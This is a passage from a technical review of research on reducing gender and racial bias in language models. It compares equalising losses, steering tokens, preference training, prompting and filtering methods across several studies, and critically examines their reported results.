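The researchers compared Llama and Qwen chat models of 3 to 72 billion parameters with an even split and found no bias to remove. Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.0004, or about 52/48. They therefore trained two Llama models only towards labour statistics, using LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them. The finding of no bias seems inconsistent with the sampling results below, in which Llama-3.1-8B is far from even.

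The distance from the statistics fell by 50% to 62% for the heavily male and heavily female occupations. For the balanced occupations it roughly tripled, but only from 0.001 to 0.003 or 0.004.

The percentages overstate the improvement, because KL divergence shrinks faster than the difference in shares. Training reduced Llama-3.1-8B's average score for heavily male occupations by 62%, from 0.181 to 0.069. For an occupation with 10% women, a model at exactly 50/50 scores 0.184, and a score of 0.069 corresponds to a model at about 32% women. A drop of about 62% in that occupation's score would therefore close about 18 of the 40 percentage points between 50% and 10%.

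Llama-3.1-8B became only slightly worse at language modelling, with perplexity rising from 12.5 to 12.6 on Wikipedia text and from 25.6 to 26.7 on GAP. Its results on five sets of benchmarks, including MMLU (exam questions) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible ending), barely changed. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, didn't improve, so the experiment doesn't support the idea that a realistic target makes models more truthful in general. Shrestha and Srinivasan did not test open-ended text. They say that anyone who adopts real-world proportions should justify the choice case by case.

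### Choosing a gender before answering

Probabilities on templates are an indirect measure of what users see. In *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*, Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026) sampled 100 answers for each of 25 British and 14 American occupations and counted the genders. They measured error as the absolute difference between the observed and target shares, averaged over occupations. If 81 of 100 answers for an occupation are "male" and the target is 50, the error for that occupation is 0.31.

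Their method adds a decision at the start of each answer. The model first produces a steering token, which stands for one gender, and then writes an answer to match. Two losses train this:

- **The KL term** compares the probabilities of the two steering tokens with the target. It works like the equalising loss on "he" and "she", except that the pair is now a pair of labels at a known position.
- **The preference term** is meant to tie the answer to the token. It uses Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which labels each sequence as desirable or undesirable, then raises the probability of the desirable ones relative to the original model and lowers that of the others.

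In the training data, the desirable sequences contain each gender in the target proportion. Each has a matching undesirable sequence in which both the gender token and the answer are switched to the other gender. The token and answer therefore agree in both sequences, so the preference term never directly penalises a "female" token followed by a male answer.

When the model is in use, the program samples one of the two tokens, and the model continues from it. This moves the random choice from the prompt into the model, where training sets the probabilities.

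| Model and method | UK, statistics | UK, even | US, statistics | US, even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | | | | |
| Original | 0.132 | 0.308 | 0.130 | 0.306 |
| Target stated in prompt | 0.209 | 0.331 | 0.231 | 0.409 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.144 | 0.080 | 0.247 | 0.051 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 0.193 | 0.500 | 0.177 | 0.500 |
| Steering token | 0.093 | 0.046 | 0.086 | 0.061 |
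| **Llama-3.1-8B** | | | | |
| Original | 0.146 | 0.342 | 0.131 | 0.356 |
| Target stated in prompt | 0.220 | 0.203 | 0.229 | 0.237 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.129 | 0.052 | 0.147 | 0.049 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 0.178 | 0.500 | 0.147 | 0.500 |
| Steering token | 0.114 | 0.076 | 0.108 | 0.091 |

For Qwen with an even British target, the error fell from 0.308 to 0.046. That is about as low as can be expected, because the share of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin differs from one half by 0.04 on average.

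Ordinary fine-tuning means training with cross-entropy on answers that already have the target proportions, much like training on gender-swapped text. For an even target, it did as well overall as the new method, the steering token. Its average error across four models and both countries was 0.068, against 0.069 for the steering token, and it was clearly better on Llama-3.1-8B. For uneven targets, the steering token did better, with an average error of 0.101 against 0.162 for ordinary fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning towards American labour statistics made Qwen worse than the original model.

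Stating the target in the prompt mostly failed. This is unsurprising because the model writes each answer separately, without information about how many men appeared in its earlier answers.

### Why one method scored exactly 0.500

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of answers and raises the probability of the accepted answer relative to the rejected one. With a target of 50%, an error of 0.500 is possible only if all 100 answers for an occupation have the same gender. Jiang and colleagues report a spread of zero across occupations, so this happened for every occupation, though the gender could still differ between them.

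They attribute the collapse to DPO seeking a single best answer. That may be right, but minimising the loss doesn't require one. If half the pairs prefer the male answer and half the female one, their effects cancel, and the loss is lowest when the model keeps the ratio it started with. The collapse could therefore be partly due to how this particular training went.

Removing parts of the steering-token method shows that its KL term matters most for gender. Qwen's error for the even British target was 0.50 without the KL term and 0.04 without the preference term, which is as good as with the full method. The preference term did help when the target was American labour statistics, where leaving it out raised the error from 0.09 to 0.28.

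Jiang and colleagues also trained the models on one country's occupations and tested them on the other's, to see whether they had merely memorised a list. With an even target, Qwen's error was 0.050, compared with 0.189 for ordinary fine-tuning. On Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary fine-tuning again did better, with an error of 0.101 against 0.134.

The check for side effects is less informative than it looks, because Qwen's MMLU score stayed at 27%, close to the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. Something was probably wrong with the test itself. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 81.4% to 81.1%, and the score for following instructions fell from 67.6% to 65.2%.

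### The effect disappears in stories

All these results come from paraphrases of a single question, "What is the gender of the nurse?" The sensible reply is that the gender hasn't been specified. A model that answers "male" half the time and "female" the other half meets the equality target, but its answers are random, and a person who asks only once doesn't benefit from the balance.

Jiang and colleagues also had the models write short stories about a day in the life of someone in each occupation, and used a second language model to identify the character's gender. With the even British target, the original and steering-token versions had the same error, 0.34 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.36 for Llama-3.1-8B. The American results were similar, and neither ordinary fine-tuning nor DPO did noticeably better.

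The training left the gender of characters in stories almost unchanged, although stories are where the argument for an equal target is strongest. The researchers suggest that the model's existing associations between jobs and gender are harder to override in longer texts. Either the model no longer chose the two tokens evenly, or the stories didn't follow the chosen token. The method could still change the tone of a story. When the target was an even mix of positive, negative and neutral stories, Llama's error fell from 0.35 to 0.22.

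## Does it work beyond English and two genders?

Nobody appears to have published a test of an equalising loss on "he", "she" and "they", or in a language such as Spanish, where articles and adjectives also carry gender. The formula extends easily to three or more options, but it requires phrases that differ only in gender, and these are scarce outside English pronouns.

### Words without an equal partner

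An equalising loss can't act on words without a counterpart, such as "pregnant" and "beard". This does no harm for "beard", because a model should associate beards with men. Garimella and colleagues want to preserve such associations, including the one between "dress" and women, and Lan and colleagues say the same of the association between Christians and churches. But a continuation-matching loss would penalise the link between "beard" and men unless its word list left out "beard". Neither team has an automatic way to tell these associations from stereotypes.

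Other words are paired with a word that means something different. The swap list in *De-amplifying Bias from Differential Privacy in Language Model Fine-tuning* (2024) pairs "governor" with "matron", "tutors" with "governesses" and "bachelor" with "spinster". After "The applicant has a", "bachelor" should be far more likely than "spinster", because the next words may be about a bachelor's degree. An equalising loss would penalise this difference as gender bias and push "spinster", a dated and often insulting word, towards the same probability.

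The tokeniser can also make a pair uneven. According to *Tokenization Matters* (2023), "his" and "her" are one token each, but "xir", "zyr", "eir" and "faer" become two. These are neopronouns, newly coined gender-neutral pronouns that rarely appear in the text from which a tokeniser learns its vocabulary. Suppose the pieces of "xir" are "x" and "ir". The gap between "his" and "xir" is then

log p(his) − log p(xir) = z_his − z_x − log p(ir | x)

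The program can read the first two terms from the logits at the current position, but the last one needs another pass through the model with "x" added to the text. If the program skipped that pass and compared "his" with "x" alone, training would make every word that starts with the token "x" more likely. Wang and Demberg's restriction to single-token words avoids the error but excludes these pronouns. *Tokenization Matters* proposes giving neopronouns the same tokenisation as "his" and "her". This would restore the simple formula, though the model would still need to learn the new tokens from very little text.

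### Equal thirds for "he", "she" and "they"

With n options, the loss rescales their probabilities to add up to 1 and takes the KL divergence from the target. For equal shares, this comes to

KL = log(e^z₁ + … + e^zₙ) − (z₁ + … + zₙ)/n − log n

With two options, it reduces to the log cosh formula. The gradient on each logit is the option's current share minus its target share.

Suppose that after "The nurse said that" a model gives "she" a probability of 0.30, "they" 0.10 and "he" 0.05. Their shares of the combined probability are 0.667, 0.222 and 0.111, and the loss is 0.270. The gradients with respect to the logits are 0.333, −0.111 and −0.222, so a step of size 1 lowers the logit for "she" and raises the other two, "he" more than "they". The new shares are 0.552, 0.287 and 0.160.

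Wang and Demberg tested their loss only on male and female words and listed this as a limitation. Qian and colleagues acknowledged that gender is not binary but restricted their loss to two genders.

Jiang and colleagues trained models towards targets with more than two options, though not for gender. They asked models for the race of a worker, with five possible answers and a target of 20% each. Qwen2.5-7B's error fell from 0.319 to 0.111. The worst possible error with five options is 0.32, so the original model gave almost every worker in an occupation the same race. An error of 0.111 could mean, for example, that one race has 48% and the others 13% each. For sentiment, which had three options and a worst possible error of 0.444, the error fell from 0.405 to 0.114. Training towards a target therefore works with more than two options, at least for answers to a direct question.

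Their method also avoids word pairs, because its steering tokens are arbitrary labels. The main experiments used the digits 0 and 1, and replacing these with "he" and "she" made little difference. A third label for non-binary characters would be easy to add, but the method would still fail to change the gender of characters in stories.

Giving "he", "she" and "they" a third each is a debatable target. Non-binary people are a small minority, so giving every resident equal weight, as Zheng and colleagues prefer, would put their share far below a third. But writers also use singular "they" for someone whose gender they don't know, such as an unspecified nurse, and for that use the target could be close to 100%. Because the same token has both uses, population statistics can't determine its share.

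### Who is "they"?

Most uses of "they" are plural, and a loss on next-token probabilities doesn't depend on whom the pronoun refers to. In the nurse example, suppose that 0.09 of the 0.10 probability of "they" refers to patients or managers and only 0.01 to the nurse. If training made the three pronouns equally likely and this split stayed the same, only about 5% of the pronouns referring to the nurse would be "they". The model could also reach the target by writing more about patients.

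BERT's internal vectors don't separate singular and plural "they" well. *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies* (2021) trained classifiers on these vectors and found that singular "they" was harder to distinguish from plural "they" than "he" was.

Current models are much better at this when they can read a finished text. Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, asked people and language models to sort 174 uses of "they" from Reddit into plural, generic ("any expert worth their salt") and specific singular. The best model, Kimi K3, was right 94.5% of the time, compared with 86.2% for the majority vote of the human annotators, though Hartmann left out cases that remained ambiguous even in context. A program could therefore count singular "they" in generated stories fairly reliably, but the count is computed from sampled text,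 so it has no direct gradient.

Replacing "he" with "they" also changes other words, as when "when he grows up" becomes "when they grow up", an example from *They, Them, Theirs* (2021). A continuation-matching loss would penalise the difference between "grows" and "grow", even though both are correct. *Gender-Inclusive Grammatical Error Correction through Augmentation* (2023) makes the swap in training text only where another expression for the same person is clearly singular. This gives the model unambiguous examples, but it doesn't help with a loss that has to be applied before the pronoun appears.

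The closest experiment to a three-way loss changed the training text rather than the loss. *From 'Showgirls' to 'Performers'* (2024) fine-tuned several models on text that used neutral nouns and singular "they" in place of gendered words. Stereotyping of men and women fell in GPT-2 and RoBERTa but rose in PHI-1.5. *Adapting Psycholinguistic Research for LLMs* (2025) tested the fine-tuned GPT-2 models and found that "they" had become much more likely than "he" or "she", even when an earlier word gave the person's gender. An equalising loss could cause the same mistake unless it has a rule for such contexts.

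Methods that compare only "he" and "she" can also affect "they" by accident. *Backpack Language Models* (2023) reports that weakening a component that encodes the stereotypical gender of jobs slightly raised the probability of "they" relative to "he" or "she". A two-way equalising loss could do the same, since it doesn't control how much probability moves to other words.

### When one noun changes the sentence

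French has no exact equivalent of singular "they". In *FairTranslate* (2025), four models with 2 to 70 billion parameters mostly translated it as "ils", the masculine plural.

Even with two genders, pairing is harder in languages with grammatical gender. "El ingeniero alemán es muy experto" means "The German engineer is very skilled". The version about a woman, "La ingeniera alemana es muy experta", changes four of the six words. After "El", "ingeniero" should be far more likely than "ingeniera", so equalising the two nouns would teach the model ungrammatical Spanish. Equalising "el" and "la" is no better, because they also precede words for objects, such as "la mesa" (the table).

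A sentence-level loss suits Spanish better because it compares two complete, grammatical versions. But it could still close the gap between their probabilities partly by making "La" more likely at the start of every sentence, including sentences about objects such as tables.

A program also has to write the second version. Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, developed a method for this with four steps:

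1. Parse the sentence and find each word's base form and grammatical tags.
2. Change the gender tag of one noun that refers to a person.
3. Work out which other tags must change. A statistical model scores how well each pair of grammatically linked words agrees and finds the most probable set of tags for the whole sentence.
4. Write each changed word in its new form.

The statistical model learns agreement from ordinary parsed sentences, so it needs no examples of swapped pairs. On sentences that native speakers had converted by hand, 90% of the Spanish words and 87% of the Hebrew words had the right form, not counting the noun that the researchers changed. These figures overstate how well the method works, since the published precision and recall imply that only about a fifth of the words had to change. Of those, the method identified 74% in Spanish and 62% in Hebrew. It often misses a second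 noun for the same person, so "un ingeniero y escritor" (an engineer and writer) may become a female engineer and a male writer.

Zmigrod and colleagues then trained recurrent language models on Wikipedia text with and without the swapped sentences. These are the log-probabilities of three Spanish openings for "the good engineer":

| Opening | Original text | With naive swap | With full method |
|---|---|---|---|
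| "El ingeniero bueno" (man) | −27.63 | −27.80 | −28.50 |
| "La ingeniera buena" (woman) | −31.34 | −31.65 | −30.46 |
| "El ingeniera bueno" (ungrammatical) | −32.22 | −27.06 | −33.49 |

The full method cut the log-probability gap between the two correct versions from 3.71 to 1.96, so the phrase for a male engineer went from being 41 times as likely as the phrase for a female engineer to 7 times as likely. The naive swap, which changes only the noun, gave a gap of 3.85 and made the ungrammatical phrase twice as likely as the correct masculine one.

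Across Spanish, Hebrew, French and Italian, the full method reduced stereotyping by an average factor of 2.5, ranging from 1.2 in Italian to 5.0 in Spanish. The paper's abstract reports no loss of grammaticality, but its results section lists Hebrew as an exception.

Zmigrod and colleagues measured stereotyping as the log-probability gap between two phrases. They used this gap only for evaluation, but it could serve directly as a sentence-level equalising loss. HEIMAT did train on French, with a continuation-matching loss, and had mixed results.

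### Four methods in Maltese

*From Measurement to Mitigation*, a July 2025 study of Maltese models, tested how well methods designed for English transfer. Maltese has a Semitic core with Romance influences, and its verbs and adjectives also mark gender. The researchers machine-translated an English list of gendered word pairs, and a linguist corrected the translations. They dropped pairs that had no Maltese equivalent or had become duplicates; for example, "gal" and "chick" both translate to "tfajla". This left 193 pairs.

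They tried four methods on BERTu, trained only on Maltese, and mBERTu, a multilingual model with further training on Maltese:

- CDA with a naive word swap
- dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training
- Auto-Debias, the continuation-matching method for masked models
- GuiDebias, a fine-tuning method intended to reduce bias without harming language modelling

The ideal score is 50 on CrowS-Pairs and zero on SEAT. The GuiDebias row shows results for training data created in Maltese. With machine-translated data, BERTu's CrowS-Pairs score rose to 57.8.

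| Method | BERTu, CrowS-Pairs | BERTu, SEAT | mBERTu, CrowS-Pairs | mBERTu, SEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4 | 0.530 | 51.2 | 0.540 |
| CDA | 49.2 | 0.460 | 48.8 | 0.462 |
| Dropout | 53.9 | 0.737 | 50.2 | 0.345 |
| Auto-Debias | 52.8 | 0.495 | 54.6 | 0.341 |
| GuiDebias | 55.5 | 0.529 | 53.3 | 0.281 |

The study's conclusion that CDA worked best holds for BERTu but not for mBERTu. CDA moved mBERTu's CrowS-Pairs score from 1.2 points above 50 to 1.2 below, which is no closer to 50, and dropout did better on both tests. Auto-Debias helped BERTu on both tests but gave conflicting results for mBERTu. GuiDebias transferred worst. It had lowered English BERT's CrowS-Pairs score from 60.5 to 53.1, but it did almost nothing for BERTu and moved mBERTu's score further from 50, despite a large improvement on SEAT.

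The CrowS-Pairs scores also seem to cover all nine types of bias in the test. English BERT's score of 60.5 matches the overall score that Lan and colleagues report, while its gender score is 58.0. The improvement from CDA may therefore not be specific to gender.

In a sample of 200 swapped sentences, 25.5% had grammatical errors, compared with the 4.4% that Gupta and colleagues found in English. The study doesn't report how well the models predicted ordinary Maltese afterwards, so damage to the model could explain part of BERTu's improvement.

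### Race with six word pairs

Garimella and colleagues' experiment on race shows how easily word pairing fails. Their six pairs were "Black" and "Caucasian", "Black" and "White", "Africa" and "America", "slave" and "manager", "musician" and "executive", and "homeless" and "leader". The last three encode racial stereotypes rather than naming racial groups. Even "Africa" and "America" aren't interchangeable. In "the United States of ___", the loss would push "Africa" towards the same probability as "America".

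The equalising loss nevertheless lowered the SEAT score for race on all three training corpora:

| Corpus | Race, no added loss | Race, equalising loss | Reduction for race | Reduction for gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.490 | 0.368 | 25% | 62% |
| Wikipedia | 0.206 | 0.132 | 36% | 63% |
| Brown | 0.396 | 0.222 | 44% | 32% |

The original BERT scored 0.236 for race, so the model trained on news ended up more biased than it began. Garimella and colleagues suggest that the word pairs and the test may both be at fault, since SEAT represents racial groups by first names such as Brad and Hakim. But training on the news text without any added loss raised the score to 0.490, and the equalising loss undid about half of that rise.

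They also report that training against one kind of bias reduced the other, but the evidence supports this in only one direction. After training on news with the race pairs, the gender score was 0.26, compared with 0.352 without an added loss. After training on Wikipedia with the gender pairs, the race score was 0.2, nearly the same as the 0.206 without an added loss.

In a separate survey, 140 crowdworkers marked 26% of the original BERT's completions as biased against African Americans. They marked 6% of the debiased model's completions as more biased than the original's. Because the second percentage is a comparison with the original model, the difference between the two doesn't measure the size of the improvement. Few African American workers responded.

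A continuation-matching loss needs only names for the groups, so it can be applied to race as well as gender. HEIMAT lowered Llama-2-7B's StereoSet score for race from 63.0 to 53.2 and its CrowS-Pairs score from 67.6 to 55.6, but did not report a StereoSet language-modelling score to rule out damage to the model.

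## How does it compare with the methods used on today's chat models?

A chat model goes through several more stages of training after pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it learns to imitate example answers to instructions. Preference training, often with DPO, then raises the probability of answers that annotators preferred. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers may follow. Any of these stages can change a gender balance that an equalising loss produced earlier. Chat models also write long answers, in which bias can appear in the plot or tone as well as in the pronouns.

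Most debiasing methods for chat models evaluate each answer as a whole. They can make individual answers less stereotyped, but few control how often men and women appear across many answers, as an equalising loss is meant to do.

### What post-training does to gender

Gadhia and colleagues could follow OLMo 3 7B through its training because the Allen Institute released the model after every stage. When the prompt didn't specify gender, most of the shift towards female characters happened during SFT, which raised their odds to 2.31 times those of the base model. The odds rose to 2.77 times the base model's after DPO and 3.14 times in the final model. These later increases are less certain because the confidence intervals overlap widely (1.72 to 3.11 after SFT, 2.14 to 4.62 for the final model). The base model also needed a differently worded prompt because it can't follow instructions, which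 may explain part of the first increase.

The SFT data don't explain the shift, because they contain only 7.7% more female words than male ones, and most of their mentions of the 15 occupations are about men. Occupation still had a much larger effect than the stage of training. The odds of a female character were 8.21 times as high for secretaries as for artists, and 0.006 times as high for carpenters as for artists.

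In a second set of 9,600 narratives, the prompt stated the person's gender, so an equalising loss on "he" and "she" would have nothing to correct. The stories about men and women still differed. Gadhia and colleagues measured variety by converting the stories to vectors and averaging the distances between them. In the base model, stories about women were 0.23 standard deviations more varied than stories about men. Post-training then made the stories about men much more varied and barely changed those about women. By the last stage, the stories about women were about 0.49 standard deviations less varied than those about men, and about 0.44 standard deviations more positive in sentiment. These differences mostly disappeared when the model chose the gender itself.

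### How DPO differs from an equalising loss

DPO looks much like a sentence-level equalising loss, since both depend on the difference in log-probability between two texts. Let D be this difference for a preferred and a rejected answer, and D₀ the same difference in a frozen copy of the model from before the training. The DPO loss is

−log σ( β × (D − D₀) )

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) and β is a constant, often 0.1. The loss starts at 0.69 and keeps falling as the preferred answer gains on the rejected one. An equalising loss, by contrast, is lowest at D = 0.

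Direct preference optimisation (DPO) suits pairs in which one answer is worse than the other, so it is a poor fit for pairs that differ only in gender. When Jiang and colleagues used it to try to get an even split, the model ended up assigning a single gender to each occupation.

### Why preference training failed on one task

*Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models* (Mahesh, 2025) compared SFT, DPO and a projection method on Llama-3.1-8B. The model had to complete "The [occupation] was" in 8 to 15 words. The sentence had to include at least one of ten "agentic" words, such as "ambitious", and one of ten "communal" words, such as "caring". Stereotypes link agentic traits with men and communal ones with women. The prompt didn't mention these words, so the model had to learn to include them from 750 example sentences (SFT) or 750 pairs of sentences (DPO).

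The projection method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a classifier on the model's internal vectors to tell male words from female ones. It then removes from those vectors the direction the classifier uses, and repeats the process until a new classifier does little better than chance.

| Method | Both kinds of word | One kind | Neither | Perplexity of the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
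| SFT | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 67.8 |
| DPO | 4.5% | 29.2% | 66.3% | 76.8 |
| INLP | 0.1% | 4.8% | 95.1% | 33.6 |

Mahesh argues that DPO failed because a preference only ranks one sentence above another. The loss doesn't require both kinds of word, so it can fall while the model still writes mostly unbalanced sentences. Mahesh concludes that preference training can't teach a rule of the form "A and B".

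That conclusion goes too far. In theory, DPO multiplies the original odds of a better answer over a worse one by e^(r/β), where r is the log-odds that annotators prefer the better answer. If annotators chose a balanced sentence over any unbalanced one 95% of the time, r would be 2.94. With Mahesh's β of 0.1, the odds would rise by a factor of about six trillion, and the model would write almost nothing but balanced sentences.

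The training data are a more likely cause. Mahesh's example of a rejected sentence describes someone as "ambitious and driven to create bold structures", which has agentic words but no communal ones. If the other rejected sentences were similar, the training data never paired a balanced sentence with one that had no trait words. Sentences without trait words made up two-thirds of the output. The learning rate for DPO was also a quarter of the rate for SFT.

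The SFT model could score well just by copying its training templates, because the 18 templates were filled with the same 20 words that the test counts. INLP's effect is hard to judge because Mahesh didn't test the unmodified Llama-3.1-8B. Without any debiasing, GPT-4o used no trait words in 87% of its completions.

The task also never compares men with women, so a model could describe every engineer as confident and caring and still write all of them as men.

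### Where preference training did reduce bias

*BiasDPO* (Allam, 2024) reports better results with Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter Microsoft model that had no earlier preference training. The training set had just over 1,100 prompts, each with a biased and an unbiased answer. One prompt asks the model to choose "he" or "she" for a nurse. The unbiased answer is that the gender can't be determined, and the biased one is "she", on the grounds that nurses are usually women.

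Accuracy on the gender questions of BBQ, a multiple-choice test of stereotypes, rose from 0.60 to 0.68. Many BBQ questions don't contain enough information to answer, so the right choice is "unknown", much like the unbiased answer about the nurse. The model also picks from a few given answers, so the better answer only has to become more probable than the stereotyped one, which is what DPO trains. Mahesh's model, by contrast, had to produce sentences of a kind it rarely wrote on its own.

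Allam's evidence on open-ended text is weaker. After training, the toxicity of Phi-2's responses to BOLD prompts fell from 0.031 to 0.030 for gender, but rose from 0.014 to 0.016 for race and from 0.047 to 0.061 for religion. Allam nevertheless writes that the trained model beat the original on every benchmark. Allam also used BBQ to choose among four versions of the loss, which probably inflates the BBQ result.

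The method had mixed results on chat models. *BiasFilter* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained four of them on Allam's pairs and had GPT-4 rate the bias of their answers from 0 to 99. On gender, the ratings improved in five of eight comparisons and got worse in three. Qwen2.5-14B improved from 19.4 to 15.8 when continuing a text, while Llama-3-8B worsened from 12.0 to 15.7 in conversation.

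### Preference training can also create a bias

Annotators may favour one gender without meaning to. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) tests how this bias affects models that initially sign their answers with women's and men's names about equally often. In votes from 60 simulated annotators, a woman's name multiplied an answer's odds of winning by about 2.7 on average. After ordinary DPO on these votes, the probability of a woman's name was 0.96 in a small Qwen model and 0.97 in Llama-3.1-8B.

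Their correction adds one term to the loss:

−log σ( β × (D − D₀) + θ × Δ )

Here Δ is 1 if only the preferred answer has a woman's name, −1 if only the rejected one does, and 0 otherwise. Training estimates θ, the strength of the annotators' bias, together with the model's weights. When an answer with a woman's name is preferred over one without, θ accounts for part of the preference, so the model learns less from that comparison. With the correction, the probability of a woman's name was 0.55 in the Qwen model and 0.49 in Llama. A separate reward model rated the answers about as highly as after ordinary DPO.

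The votes can't show whether annotators are biased towards women's names or whether answers with those names are better. The method therefore roughly keeps the model's previous proportions by default. A developer who wants 50/50 has to set that target, as with an equalising loss.

The starting models already had the balance that an equalising loss aims for, and DPO removed it. Balancing a model during pretraining is therefore not enough if the annotators used later share a bias. The size of the effect with real annotators is unknown, because the experiments with them covered only length and formatting.

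Developers can check a reward model for this problem before they train with it. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) compares the scores a reward model gives to two sentences that differ only in a gendered expression, using sets of 240 such pairs.

### Debiasing with a prompt

Many companies and users can reach a model only through its text interface. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), a team mostly at Apple, tested whether instructions can remove bias in that situation. They used WinoBias, which tests whether a model can tell whom a pronoun refers to. They measured how much more often the model picks each occupation when the pronoun is male than when it is female, so the ideal score is zero.

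On Llama 3 8B, the average difference was about 28 percentage points without a debiasing prompt.

| Prompt | Average difference | Accuracy on unambiguous sentences |
|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 27.8 | 94.9% |
| Instruction to avoid bias | 25.8 | 94.2% |
| Explain possible biases, then answer | 29.0 | 94.0% |
| Answer, then revise to remove bias | 29.6 | 93.6% |
| Replace gendered terms with neutral ones first | 5.7 | 90.3% |
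| State that most workers defy the stereotype | 9.3 | 96.0% |

General requests to be fair did little or made things worse. The neutral placeholders worked much better, probably because they hide the gender while the model reasons about the facts. The last prompt contains false statements, for example that most drummers are women, and its writer must already know which stereotype to counter.

No prompt worked consistently on all four models. Sivakumar and colleagues judge this mainly by whether the same occupations lean male or female before and after prompting. With the neutral placeholders, the correlation between the biases before and after was 0.69 for Llama 3 8B but still 0.95 for Mistral 7B. But a correlation doesn't show how large the biases are. It would still be 1 if a prompt cut every occupation's bias by 90%.

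The same study also supports the finding that post-training leaves occupational stereotypes in place. The biases of the base and instruction-tuned versions correlated at 0.99 for Mistral 7B and 0.98 for Falcon 40B.

### Filtering and revising during generation

Other methods intervene while the model writes. Cheng and colleagues' BiasFilter generates up to eight candidate passages of 128 tokens, keeps the four that score best for fairness and continues from those. The scores come from a separate model that the researchers trained with DPO on about 3,400 pairs of more and less biased answers. The chat model doesn't change, so the method also works on models such as GPT-4o.

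| Model | Gender bias rating before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 15.8 | 9.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 22.3 | 15.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 19.4 | 15.2 |
| GPT-4o | 10.4 | 6.7 |

GPT-4 provided these ratings and had also rated the answers used to train the filter, so the test favours the method. All the ratings, before and after, fall between 0 and 39, the range for neutral and respectful text in the rating instructions. Regard, measured with a separate classifier, also improved, from 0.39 to 0.46 for GPT-4o. This is some independent support, but the regard score is an average over the texts and doesn't compare men with women.

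*Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models* (Raheem, 2026) debiases text one word at a time. In the most successful of its three schemes, a judge model scores each new word for fairness and fluency. If the fairness score is too low, the judge explains the problem and the generator tries again. On 100 English sentences with a blank to fill in, GPT-4o-mini's fairness score rose from 0.52 to 0.92, where 1 is ideal. In continuations of 20 words, it rose from 0.46 to about 0.65. That second test had only ten prompts, and GPT-4o-mini was both generator and judge. Three smaller models, with 3 to 4 billion parameters, lost much of their fluency in open-ended text.

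Simply choosing the best of several candidate words worked poorly. For Llama 3.2 3B, it lowered the fairness score from 0.56 to 0.52. Raheem attributes this to small models generating nearly identical candidates, which leaves the judge little to choose from.

Both methods score one text at a time, so neither can train a model towards a set proportion of men and women. In one of Raheem's prompts, nurses turn to a new lead surgeon. The judge gave the continuation with "him" a fairness score of 0.30 and those with "her" 1.00. A model that made every surgeon a woman would get a perfect score on this prompt, whereas an equalising loss would push the model towards making half of them women.

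Filtering can also magnify a small preference. Suppose half of all candidates are about women and the filter scores them slightly higher, other things being equal. If it keeps the best of every eight, 99.6% of the final texts will be about women.

### Access, cost and ordinary answers

| Method | Access needed | Main cost | What it acts on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalising loss | Logits and gradients | One training run | Probabilities of paired words or sentences |
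| Preference training | Weights | Answer pairs and one training run | Ranking of whole answers |
| Debiasing prompt | Text only | Longer prompts or repeated queries | Instructions |
| Filtering | Text only | Up to eight times the tokens, plus scoring | Choice among passages |
| Judge and revision | Text only | About one judge call per word | Individual words |

Training is done once, while filtering and revision add computation to every answer. Mahesh's DPO runs took 3 to 4 hours each on one graphics processor. Raheem tried to reduce the number of judge calls with a quick check of whether a word could be biased at all. But for the revision scheme on GPT-4o-mini, this raised the total from 2.2 to 2.7 model calls per word, because the check needs a call for every word.

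There is little evidence on how any of these methods affects ordinary answers. Training with an equalising loss barely changed perplexity in Shrestha and Srinivasan's test of Llama-3.1-8B, but raised it by more than half in Wang and Demberg's test of GPT-2 small. BiasFilter lowered the perplexity of the generated text in 17 of 18 comparisons, but this is a different measure from perplexity on held-out text, and bland or repetitive writing can also lower it. Both Raheem and Cheng and colleagues tested only prompts designed to bring out bias, so their results don't show how the methods affect answers to ordinary requests, such as for a recipe or a cover letter.

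An equalising loss could in principle run alongside SFT or preference training, since those stages already compute the logits it needs. The experiments with such losses used open models, mostly with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and do not show whether any developer of a frontier model trains with one. If any does, the loss has not produced an even gender split in fiction, judging by a study by Zheng and colleagues in which six recent models invented mostly female chief executives.

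## Do better scores mean fairer text, and does the text stay fluent?

A model that improves on one measure of bias often fails to improve on another. Most of the evidence for this comes from studies of word vectors and BERT-sized models between 2019 and 2021, but data from 2026 on Llama and Qwen models also support it. These models' next-token probabilities tracked the gender balance of sampled answers closely for American occupations but poorly for British ones. Fluency tests are also weak, because errors in a few pronouns hardly change average perplexity.

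### Bias that remains in word vectors

*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) examined two methods for making word vectors gender-neutral. Both define a word's bias as the component of its vector along the direction from "she" to "he". One method removes that component from finished vectors. The other trains new vectors that hold most of the gender information in a single coordinate, which the user can then drop.

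Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words in the original vectors and used a clustering algorithm to split them into two groups. Before debiasing, the groups matched the words' gender associations 99.9% of the time for one method and 100% for the other. After debiasing, they still matched 92.5% and 85.6% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. A classifier trained on 1,000 biased words also predicted the original associations of 4,000 others with 88.9% and 96.5% accuracy.

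This happens because the methods change each word's distance from "he" and "she" but barely change its distance from other words. "Nurse" becomes equally far from both pronouns but stays near "receptionist" and "caregiver". Gonen and Goldberg worry that a program for screening job applications could use such groups of words to favour men without being given an applicant's gender.

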